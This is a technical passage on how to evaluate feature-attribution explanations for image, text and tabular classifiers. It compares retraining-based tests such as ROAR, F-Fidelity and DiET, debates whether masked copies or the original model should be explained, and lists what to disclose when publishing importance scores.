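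The bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Removing random pixels is therefore too easy a control for these two methods, and removing random rectangles would be fairer.

### Features with negative scores

Many explanation methods give a feature a negative score if it counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so it removes those with negative scores last. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this makes good explanations look bad.

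Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and pointed ears are visible in 90% of the cat photographs and 30% of the dog photographs. Pointed ears are then evidence for "cat". They get a positive score in cat photographs, where ROAR removes them, and a negative score in dog photographs, where they stay. In the modified dataset, only dogs have pointed ears, so the new classifier can identify those dogs with certainty. Both explanations were correct, but the removal turned weak evidence against "dog" into proof of "dog". Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for features that several classes share.

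Parts of the object itself can also get negative scores. Suppose "4" and "9" are the only classes and start out equally likely. If a stroke raises the logit of "4" by 1 and the logit of "9" by 2, the probability of "4" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, even though the stroke supports "4". An explanation that uses probabilities therefore gives the stroke a negative score for "4", and the stroke is not removed.

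The simplest fix for the sign problem is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues report in an appendix that squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking, moved the three basic methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better. This improvement was much smaller than SmoothGrad-Squared's lead, so the sign problem explains only part of ROAR's results.

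Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. The first version of their test retrains the classifier from scratch, as in the keeping test of Hooker and colleagues. The second fine-tunes the original classifier, and the third fine-tunes only its final layer, the classification head. They tried these tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), with a different network for each. The table shows the accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels removed.

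| Dataset and test | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, keep and retrain | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, keep and tune the head | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR (lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep and retrain | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
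| CIFAR-10, keep and tune the head | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| STL-10, ROAR (lower is better) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, keep and retrain | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL-10, keep and tune the head | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

On MNIST, integrated gradients ranks last under ROAR but first under both keeping tests. It also ranks first in the keeping tests on the other datasets, although on CIFAR-10 with full retraining its lead over SmoothGrad is smaller than the variation between runs.

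Tuning only the head also takes much less computation. Cai and colleagues put the saving at a factor of 100, because tuning uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs. The actual factor depends on how long the original training took. Tuning took 10 epochs, compared with 30 for the original training on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL-10, so with a tenth of the data the savings were about 30, 80 and 300 times.

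Retraining only the head takes less compute, but it brings back some of the problem that ROAR was meant to solve, because the frozen layers were not trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing. On CIFAR-10 with random pixels kept, accuracy is 63.3% after full retraining but only 19.1% after retraining just the head.

Mask leakage also remains. In a keeping test it raises accuracy, which now improves the explanation's score. On MNIST, the positions of the kept pixels might trace the digit even if their values were hidden. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much of the 99.0% comes from leakage.

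### Choosing a test because its results look right

Before running their tests, Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that integrated gradients would beat SmoothGrad, which would beat plain gradients. The results of the keeping tests match this order and ROAR's don't, which they count in favor of the keeping tests and against ROAR.

This is partly circular, since people run such tests to find out which method is best. The problem showed up on ImageNet, where Cai and colleagues tuned only the heads of two pretrained networks. On ResNet-50, the results were roughly as expected. On Swin-T, a windowed vision transformer, integrated gradients did no better than random, whether its top pixels were kept or removed. This time they blamed the explanation method. If expected results support the test and unexpected ones only discredit the method, no result could count against the test.

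They do give reasons for blaming integrated gradients. The method adds up gradients along a straight path, and the output may barely change along most of that path. Adding noise to the points on the path restored good results on Swin-T, which shows that the test can still tell methods apart on that network.

Their other reason is less convincing. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both features a score of zero, although each matters alone. But the Shapley values are also zero, because each feature adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. The example therefore doesn't show a fault specific to integrated gradients.

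The case against ROAR doesn't depend on the expected order, since the sign problem is derived separately and the squaring experiment supports it. The case for the keeping tests depends more on that order. Integrated gradients may also have a built-in advantage, because it starts from the same blank value that the tests use as a fill. A more independent check would use explanations whose order of quality is known in advance.

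### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, present a test of their own and check it in this way. Instead of retraining on each explanation's masks, they use random-mask training once and then test every explanation on the same model:

1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on inputs with up to 10% of their features removed at random.
2. For each test input, take the features that the explanation ranks highest and remove a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
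3. Repeat this 50 times and record the average fall in accuracy. A larger fall is better.
4. Do the same with the lower-ranked features, where a smaller fall is better.

If an explanation names 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image, half of them, or 50, are removed. If it names 400, half would be 200, but the cap limits the removal to 100. The cap keeps the number of missing features within the range that the copy was trained on. The copy never trains on masks from an explanation, which prevents mask leakage.

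To get explanations of known quality, Zheng and colleagues took maps from SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse maps from a network's later layers. They made six versions of each map, with added noise ranging from 0% to 100%. A valid test should rank the versions from least to most noisy.

The table shows how well four tests did this for a ResNet when they removed the top-ranked pixels. It combines results for explanations that highlight between 5% and 95% of the image. The signs are reversed here so that 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 means the exact opposite. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of six versions gives 0.94. "Partial removal" is an earlier test that also removes a random part of the top-ranked features, but without fine-tuning or a cap.

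| Dataset and explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When they removed the lower-ranked pixels instead, all four tests ranked the versions perfectly.

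ROAR did worst on Grad-CAM explanations. On CIFAR-100, it ranked them almost exactly backward, so adding noise to an explanation improved the explanation's score. A preference for smooth masks would have lowered the score, because noise makes masks less smooth. Mask leakage is a more likely cause, since noise also breaks up the outline that reveals the label.

Partial removal matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing less of the input, and fine-tuning seems to have mattered mainly in the hardest case. Fine-tuning also helped on a dataset of sensor readings for detecting boiler faults. When the researchers removed the lower-ranked features from that data, F-Fidelity scored 0.86, compared with 0.53 for partial removal, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.22 for plain removal.

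For text, plain removal was already nearly perfect on SST-2 and BoolQ. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the original classifiers handle missing features. Removing 10% of the pixels cut the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.2% to 41.8%, while removing 10% of the words cut one text classifier's accuracy only from 82.5% to 79.8%. After fine-tuning, the ResNet kept 73.0%, but a vision transformer's accuracy on complete images fell from 50.3% to 46.9%, so fine-tuning can noticeably change the model.

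The check with noisy explanations is better than agreement with theory, but it shows only that a test can detect noise. Real explanation methods also differ in other ways, such as how they treat negative scores. The scattered masks used in training also differ from the concentrated masks of a good explanation, a limit of random-mask training noted earlier.

### Which test to use

F-Fidelity is the best-supported way to compare explanation methods on images or sensor data. It needs one round of fine-tuning, however many methods are compared. The original classifier is worth testing first, by measuring its accuracy with a random 5% and 10% of the features removed. If accuracy barely falls, as with the text classifiers, removing features without fine-tuning is probably enough.

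ROAR instead identifies which features hold information about the label that a new model couldn't find elsewhere. This is useful when deciding what data to collect. The test is safest for tables when it removes the same columns from every row, because a mask that never varies can't leak the label. Anyone who reports ROAR scores for images should rank by absolute score, include random rectangles as a control and train one network on the masks alone. ROAD is a substitute that takes less computation when the removed pixels are scattered.

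Tuning only the head is a good way to test whether the top-ranked features are enough for the original model's existing layers. EVAL-X is still better for detecting explanations that encode the label in their choice of features.

All these tests average over many inputs, so they can compare methods but can't show whether a particular explanation is accurate. A method that ranks first in every test may still give a misleading map of one patient's scan.

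## Whether retraining changes the model being explained

Suppose a classifier receives two features, x₁ and x₂, that always equal the label, which is 0 or 1 equally often. The original model learned to output x₁ and ignore x₂. When both features are 1, it gives class 1 a probability of 1.

One way to remove a feature is to replace it with 0.5, its average value. Removing x₁ then lowers the original model's output to 0.5, and removing x₂ changes nothing. A masked copy instead learns to output 1 from x₂ alone, because whenever x₂ was 1 and x₁ was missing in its training, the original's output for the complete input was 1. A model trained with random masks learns the same thing from the labels.

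| | Original, 0.5 as replacement | Masked copy or random-mask model |
|---|---|---|
| v(S), none kept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(S), x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| v(S), x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(S), both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

In the middle column, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything. In the right column, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets the average, 0.25.

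Both columns are correct. The right column matches the benchmark m(S) from the first section, since the original outputs 1 for every complete input in which x₂ is 1. By this standard, the replacement value causes an error of 0.5. But the scores of 0.5 and 0 describe exactly how the original computes its output. Researchers disagree about which column an explanation should report, and therefore about whether a retrained model can be used in place of the original.

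### The case against stand-ins

Jain and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from a retrained network might not hold for the original, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their ROAR test. In the example, if x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors, the copy's equal scores suggest that the system would still work if either one failed. But if the first sensor fails and the software fills the gap with 0.5, the original's predictions are no better than chance.

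Hooker and colleagues argue that ROAR is still useful because, if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. But accuracy may not fall if other features carry the same information. When x₁ and x₂ are duplicates, a new classifier can reach full accuracy with either one removed. An explanation that correctly ranks x₁ first therefore gets the same poor result as one that wrongly ranks x₂ first.

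For models that explicitly select their features, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the features the model ignores before retraining. With x₂ masked throughout, removing x₁ would cut the new classifier's accuracy to 50%, which is the right result. But this requires knowing which features the original model ignores, which is often what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

A fall in accuracy can mislead too. Cai and colleagues point out that a trained model may not use features in proportion to the information they hold. If the original model overlooked a useful feature, removing that feature would still lower the accuracy of a new classifier that had learned to use it. This is one of their reasons for retraining only the final layer, which can't start using x₂ if the frozen layers don't pass it on.

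Jain and colleagues' ablation test on a vision transformer showed that even training the same way with a different random seed produces a model that needs its own explanation. Anyone who explains a retrained model should expect it to differ from the original by at least that much.

### Training with masks before deployment

Hase and colleagues accept that a retrained model is a different model, which is why they object to judging explanations with a separate evaluation model such as EVAL-X. They propose training the classifier on masked inputs before anyone uses it, so that the model being explained is the one that makes the decisions.

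Madsen and colleagues take the same view. They want to measure how well an explanation describes one specific model, and they argue that retraining after deployment makes this impossible. They call a classifier that has had masked fine-tuning a "faithfulness measurable model". The term means that one can test explanations of the model by masking, whether or not a good explanation exists.

In the example, scores of 0.25 and 0.25 would be accurate for such a model, because it still outputs 1 when x₁ is hidden. Training with masks has made the model more robust as well as easier to explain, which is the best argument for this approach. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, this training reduced accuracy on complete texts only slightly.

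Like any retraining, random-mask training doesn't help explain past decisions. Scores based on masking also show what happens when a value is unknown, which can differ from what happens when the value changes. Random-mask training teaches the model what to do when a feature is missing, but in the example it includes no inputs where x₁ and x₂ disagree. The trained model might follow x₁ whenever it is present and use x₂ only when x₁ is missing. Both features would still score 0.25, but changing x₂ from 1 to 0 in a complete input would not change the output.

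### The case for masked copies

Covert, Kim and Lee agree that training the classifier itself with masks is more direct, but note that this doesn't help explain a model already trained without masks. A copy of that model, trained with masks, can be used to explain it. They describe the copy's output as a "best-effort prediction" from the visible patches.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the strongest case for such averages. The "data manifold" is the set of realistic inputs. Filling in missing values from other rows, or "splicing", often produces inputs outside this set, so Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over inputs within it. One of their two ways of doing this is to train a masked copy.

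They show with census data how splicing can hide discrimination. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. When the explanations were computed with spliced inputs, the importance of sex fell to zero in the second network, but with realistic inputs, the explanations were similar for both. The second network could presumably infer sex from other columns, so an auditor who trusted the zero would have approved a model that treated almost everyone the same as before.

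Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the right explanation was known. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made the row an outlier. An outlier detector classified every row correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Scores from spliced inputs failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when noise was low and two-thirds when it was higher. Scores from realistic inputs failed far less often.

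The failure occurs because the removal rule splices a row of zeros with a row of ones. This produces a row whose features disagree, which the detector correctly classifies as an outlier.

A third experiment shows a drawback of this approach. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from ten yes/no features, such as whether a person had used ecstasy, whether they had used LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and computed how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages matched the single forest's realistic-input scores. Frye and colleagues think this confirms that their scores show which features are predictive. But if 1,024 other forests give the same scores, we can't learn much from the scores that is specific to the forest being explained.

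As shown earlier, a masked copy and a model trained on the labels have the same target if the original model's probabilities are correct. So the better the original model is, the less we can learn about it in particular from a masked copy.

### True to the model or true to the data

Some researchers would rather explain what the original model does with altered inputs, even if its responses are odd. This approach needs no second model, and anyone can check the scores by running the original model again. It suits questions about faults and changes, such as the scanner fault mentioned earlier.

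Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They compare two definitions of v(S) for tables. "Interventional" values fill the missing columns with values from other rows, regardless of what the kept columns contain. "Observational" values average over rows that agree with the kept columns, so they equal m(S). In the duplicate example, drawing the replacement for x₁ from other rows gives an average output of 0.5, and the interventional scores are again 0.5 and 0.

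Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with health survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero. Its observational score was not zero, because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues note that this could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that was deliberately left out. But an observational score above zero doesn't show that the model used the feature.

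They recommend being true to the model when the explanation is for someone refused a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score. They then replaced as many as ten features with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

That result was guaranteed. For a linear model with weights β_i and feature averages μ_i, the interventional score is

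$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

This is exactly how much the output falls when feature i moves to its average, so no other ranking could have done better on this test. The experiment is better understood as an illustration of what interventional scores mean. It also concerns only the model's predicted risk, and an applicant who changed the top-ranked feature might be no more likely to repay.

For scientific discovery, they recommend being true to the data. Using measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, they constructed an artificial drug response from 40 of the genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the Lasso had dropped.

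Interventional scores did about as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the observational scores took six hours. In the duplicate example, such a model might output the average of x₁ and x₂. Its interventional scores would be 0.25 each, and they would be true to the model because it uses both inputs. Random-mask training can similarly change the scores partly by changing what the model relies on.

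### Replies to Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues used linear models, whose responses to impossible and real inputs follow from the same weights. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Frye and colleagues therefore argue that spliced inputs do not give a controlled test of how a network uses its features, since the network never learned how to respond to them. The objection is strong for deep networks. Since a network's response can change with the fill color, such scores are true to the model only for the removal rule used.

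Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticize both sides. Observational values can give two correlated features similar credit even if the model uses only one, and interventional values depend on behavior that may never matter in practice. They also say that training a masked copy is even harder than training the original model. Their compromise, ManifoldShap, fills missing features independently, as interventional values do, but counts only results that fall in a region Z of realistic inputs:

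$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,|\,do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr].$$

The "do" means setting the kept features to their values without changing how the others vary. In practice, a second classifier labels the results as realistic or unrealistic.

The compromise can't distinguish which of two identical features the model uses. If x₂ is 1 and x₁ is missing, the candidates for x₁ are 0 and 1, but 0 never occurs with x₂ = 1, so ManifoldShap discards it. The output is then always 1, and the scores are 0.25 and 0.25, the same as the masked copy's. The method can help when two features usually agree but sometimes differ, because some realistic inputs can then be used to tell which one the model uses.

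*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the answer depend on why the features are correlated. It shows that, for linear models with two features, the causal scores equal the interventional ones (here 0.5 and 0) if a common cause produces both features, and the observational ones (here 0.25 and 0.25) if the features influence each other in a cycle. This approach is principled, but it requires causal knowledge that few people have about image patches.

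The choice between the two kinds of score is still open. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both for four prediction tasks on US census data and calls the question of how to connect a model to Shapley values controversial.

### Why agreement on complete inputs proves so little

Someone who defends a copy will often show that it makes the same predictions as the original on complete inputs. But models that agree on every complete input can still respond differently when features are missing. Frye and colleagues explain how to construct such models. If the data always satisfy some equation, one can add any multiple of it to a model without changing a single output on real data. In the duplicate example, x₂ − x₁ is always zero, so all the functions

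$$f_c(x)=x_1+c\,(x_2-x_1)$$

give the same output on real inputs, whatever the number c. With 0.5 as the replacement value, their Shapley values are 0.5(1 − c) for x₁ and 0.5c for x₂. The original has c = 0. With c = 1, the model uses only x₂ and the scores are 0 and 0.5. With c = 3, they are −1 and 1.5, although its outputs on impossible inputs are then no longer valid probabilities. A perfect masked copy gives 0.25 and 0.25 for every one of these models.

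Comparing outputs on complete inputs therefore can't show which feature the original uses or whether a copy handles masked inputs well. A badly trained copy that never learned to predict from x₂ alone would also match the original on every complete input, and its scores would happen to be 0.5 and 0.

Comparing the two models on masked inputs raises a different problem. People train a copy because they distrust the original's outputs on those inputs, so they want the copy's outputs to differ. A copy that reproduced all of the original's outputs there would be useless, and each error it corrects makes it less like the original.

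Researchers can examine how accurately a copy estimates m(S) by measuring its loss on new masked inputs. No measurement of the copy can settle whether m(S) is the right thing to know, because that depends on what the reader of the explanation wants to find out.

High average agreement can also hide the most important differences. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple linear models to the outputs of neural networks. Some matched the network closely but failed to reproduce the extra accuracy that made the network better than a simple model. In several cases, the fitted models predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Masked copies are a different type of stand-in, but a small average difference between a copy and the original can likewise contain most of what was worth explaining.

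### Planted shortcuts

A more informative check is to give the original model a shortcut and see whether explanations of the retrained model find it. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, did this with chest X-rays labeled "normal" or "pneumonia". They put a small, barely visible patch of noise at a random place in every normal X-ray and trained a ResNet-18. To confirm that the network relied on the patch, they put patches on the pneumonia X-rays instead, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

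They then adapted the network with a method called DiET (Distractor Erasure Tuning), which starts from a duplicate of the original and repeats three steps:

1. For each image, find a mask that hides as much as possible while changing the duplicate's output as little as possible.
2. Round the mask, so that each region is either kept or hidden.
3. Update the duplicate so that it gives nearly the same output for the masked and complete images, while staying close to the original on complete images.

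DiET requires less change to the model than random-mask training does, because it prepares the model only for the one mask it finds for each image instead of for many different masks.

The table shows how well the highest-ranked pixels overlapped with the planted patch, with 1 being a perfect match. The table also shows results for handwritten digits hidden among smaller digits and noise, where the correct answer was the area of the large digit.

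| Explanation | X-rays | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.821 | 0.461 |
| FullGrad | 0.528 | 0.389 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.045 | 0.252 |
| Gradients | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.000 | 0.295 |

The X-ray result is good evidence because the accuracy test had shown, without removing anything, what the original model used. But it favors DiET in one way, because DiET looks for the smallest region that preserves the output. Healthy lungs also indicate that an X-ray is normal, so they partly duplicate the information in the patch, and DiET would tend to choose the tiny patch over a pair of lungs whichever one the original relied on. The digits are a weaker test because the researchers defined the correct area by how they had made the images and did not confirm that the network used all of it.

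Bhalla and colleagues also report that the adapted network's predictions matched the original's on 99.5% to 100% of complete images across three datasets. When the adapted network was given only the masked images, its predictions still matched the original's predictions for the complete ones in 97.5% to 100% of cases, so the masks kept enough information to reproduce the predictions. These comparisons don't include the original's predictions for the masked images, so they don't show what it would do with them.

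In their most useful check on the original model, they hid the pixels that DiET ranked lowest and ran the model on the masked images. It generally stayed more accurate than when gradient-based methods ranked the pixels. If a copy's explanations also work on the original, the objection to explaining a copy instead is much weaker, at least where the original can handle the masks.

A stricter experiment with two shortcuts would train the original on X-rays with a tag only in the left corner, then train the masked copy on X-rays that always have a second tag in the right corner as well. The original never learned to use the right tag, so any credit the copy gives it must come from the correlation. This would directly measure how much credit a copy transfers to unused features.

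### Other checks on a copy

Comparing a copy with the original at low removal rates takes little compute. When little is missing, the rest of the input usually determines the output, so m(S) should be close to the original's ordinary prediction. The original is also most reliable at these rates, as it was in Covert, Kim and Lee's patch-removal experiment.

The average difference between the copy and the original can hide large differences on particular masks. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two of 100 features and the other 98 are irrelevant. If five features are removed at random, x₁ is among them only 5% of the time, so the two models agree on about 95% of the masks. Removing one feature at a time reveals the difference, because the outputs differ by 0.5 when x₁ is missing. Evaluations should therefore report the largest differences as well as the average.

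A large difference can come from the original model rather than the copy. If the original handles a few missing pixels badly, like the ResNet that Zheng and colleagues tested, even a perfect copy would give different outputs. The comparison is most useful when the original has passed the tests in the second section at the same removal rate.

Training several copies with different random seeds shows how much the scores depend on randomness in training. If the copies disagree on masked inputs, none of them is a reliable estimate of m(S). But agreement doesn't show that the copies describe what the original model uses. In the duplicate example, every well-trained copy gives 0.25 and 0.25.

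Some researchers compare the explanations themselves. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does this for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. Its stand-in can handle graphs whose edges have fractional weights, which the original was not trained on. On ordinary graphs, the two models made similar predictions, and their highest-ranked edges largely matched. The paper concludes that the stand-in preserves the original's reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because the comparison relies on explanations of the original. The stand-in is needed only if those explanations are inaccurate, in which case matching them is weak evidence.

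The scores can describe a different model even when the original's weights are unchanged. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) trains a masked copy as a small branch attached to a frozen vision transformer, so only about 3% of the parameters need training. This saves memory and leaves the deployed model intact, but the scores still describe the branch. The paper reports that the branch predicts more accurately than the original classifier. Higher accuracy is the aim on masked images, but on complete images it would mean that the two sometimes disagree.

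The most direct evidence comes from complete, realistic inputs on which the correlated features differ. If a hospital suspects that a classifier relies on a tag, it can photograph the same film with and without the tag and run the original classifier on both images. This test needs no removal rule or second model. It works only for features that someone can separate in practice, so it can confirm a few important claims but can't produce a full set of scores.

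### Corrected outputs

Correcting the original model's outputs also changes the function that the scores explain. The original model computes f, but the scores explain R(f), where R is the correction. With MCal and ReCalX, R varies with the removal rate.

In one respect, though, a correction stays closer to the original model than a copy does. If x₁ is missing and the original ignores x₂, its output is the same whether x₂ is 0 or 1. A correction can't recover information that isn't in that output, so x₂ would still get no credit.

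### What to disclose

Readers can't tell from a heat map or a ranked list which function produced it. Anyone who publishes importance scores should state:

- Which model the scores describe: the deployed model, a masked copy, a model trained on the labels, or the deployed model with corrected outputs. If there was a second model, they should say what data, masks and targets it was trained with.
- The removal rule, the range of removal rates, and whether missing features were filled in independently or inferred from the others. In the duplicate example, this choice alone determines whether x₂ scores 0 or 0.25.
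- Whether the scores explain a probability or a logit, for which class, and what the output is when everything is missing.
- How the deployed model performed in tests for missingness bias under the same conditions.
- For a copy, its average and largest differences from the deployed model on complete inputs and at low removal rates, and how much the scores vary between seeds.
- Which features are strongly correlated. It is safer to score such features as one group, because the total for x₁ and x₂ is 0.5 under either method.
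- Which model computed any quality score, such as sufficiency. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) finds that text classifiers respond to masking in their own particular ways, which undermines comparisons between models.

A short version for the brain-scan classifier, with invented numbers, might read: "These scores come from a copy of the classifier, which we trained on 20,000 scans to reproduce the original's probabilities when random patches are missing. The scores show which regions carry information about the classifier's output, and may highlight regions that the classifier does not use. On complete scans, the copy's probabilities differ from the classifier's by 0.01 on average and by 0.08 at most."
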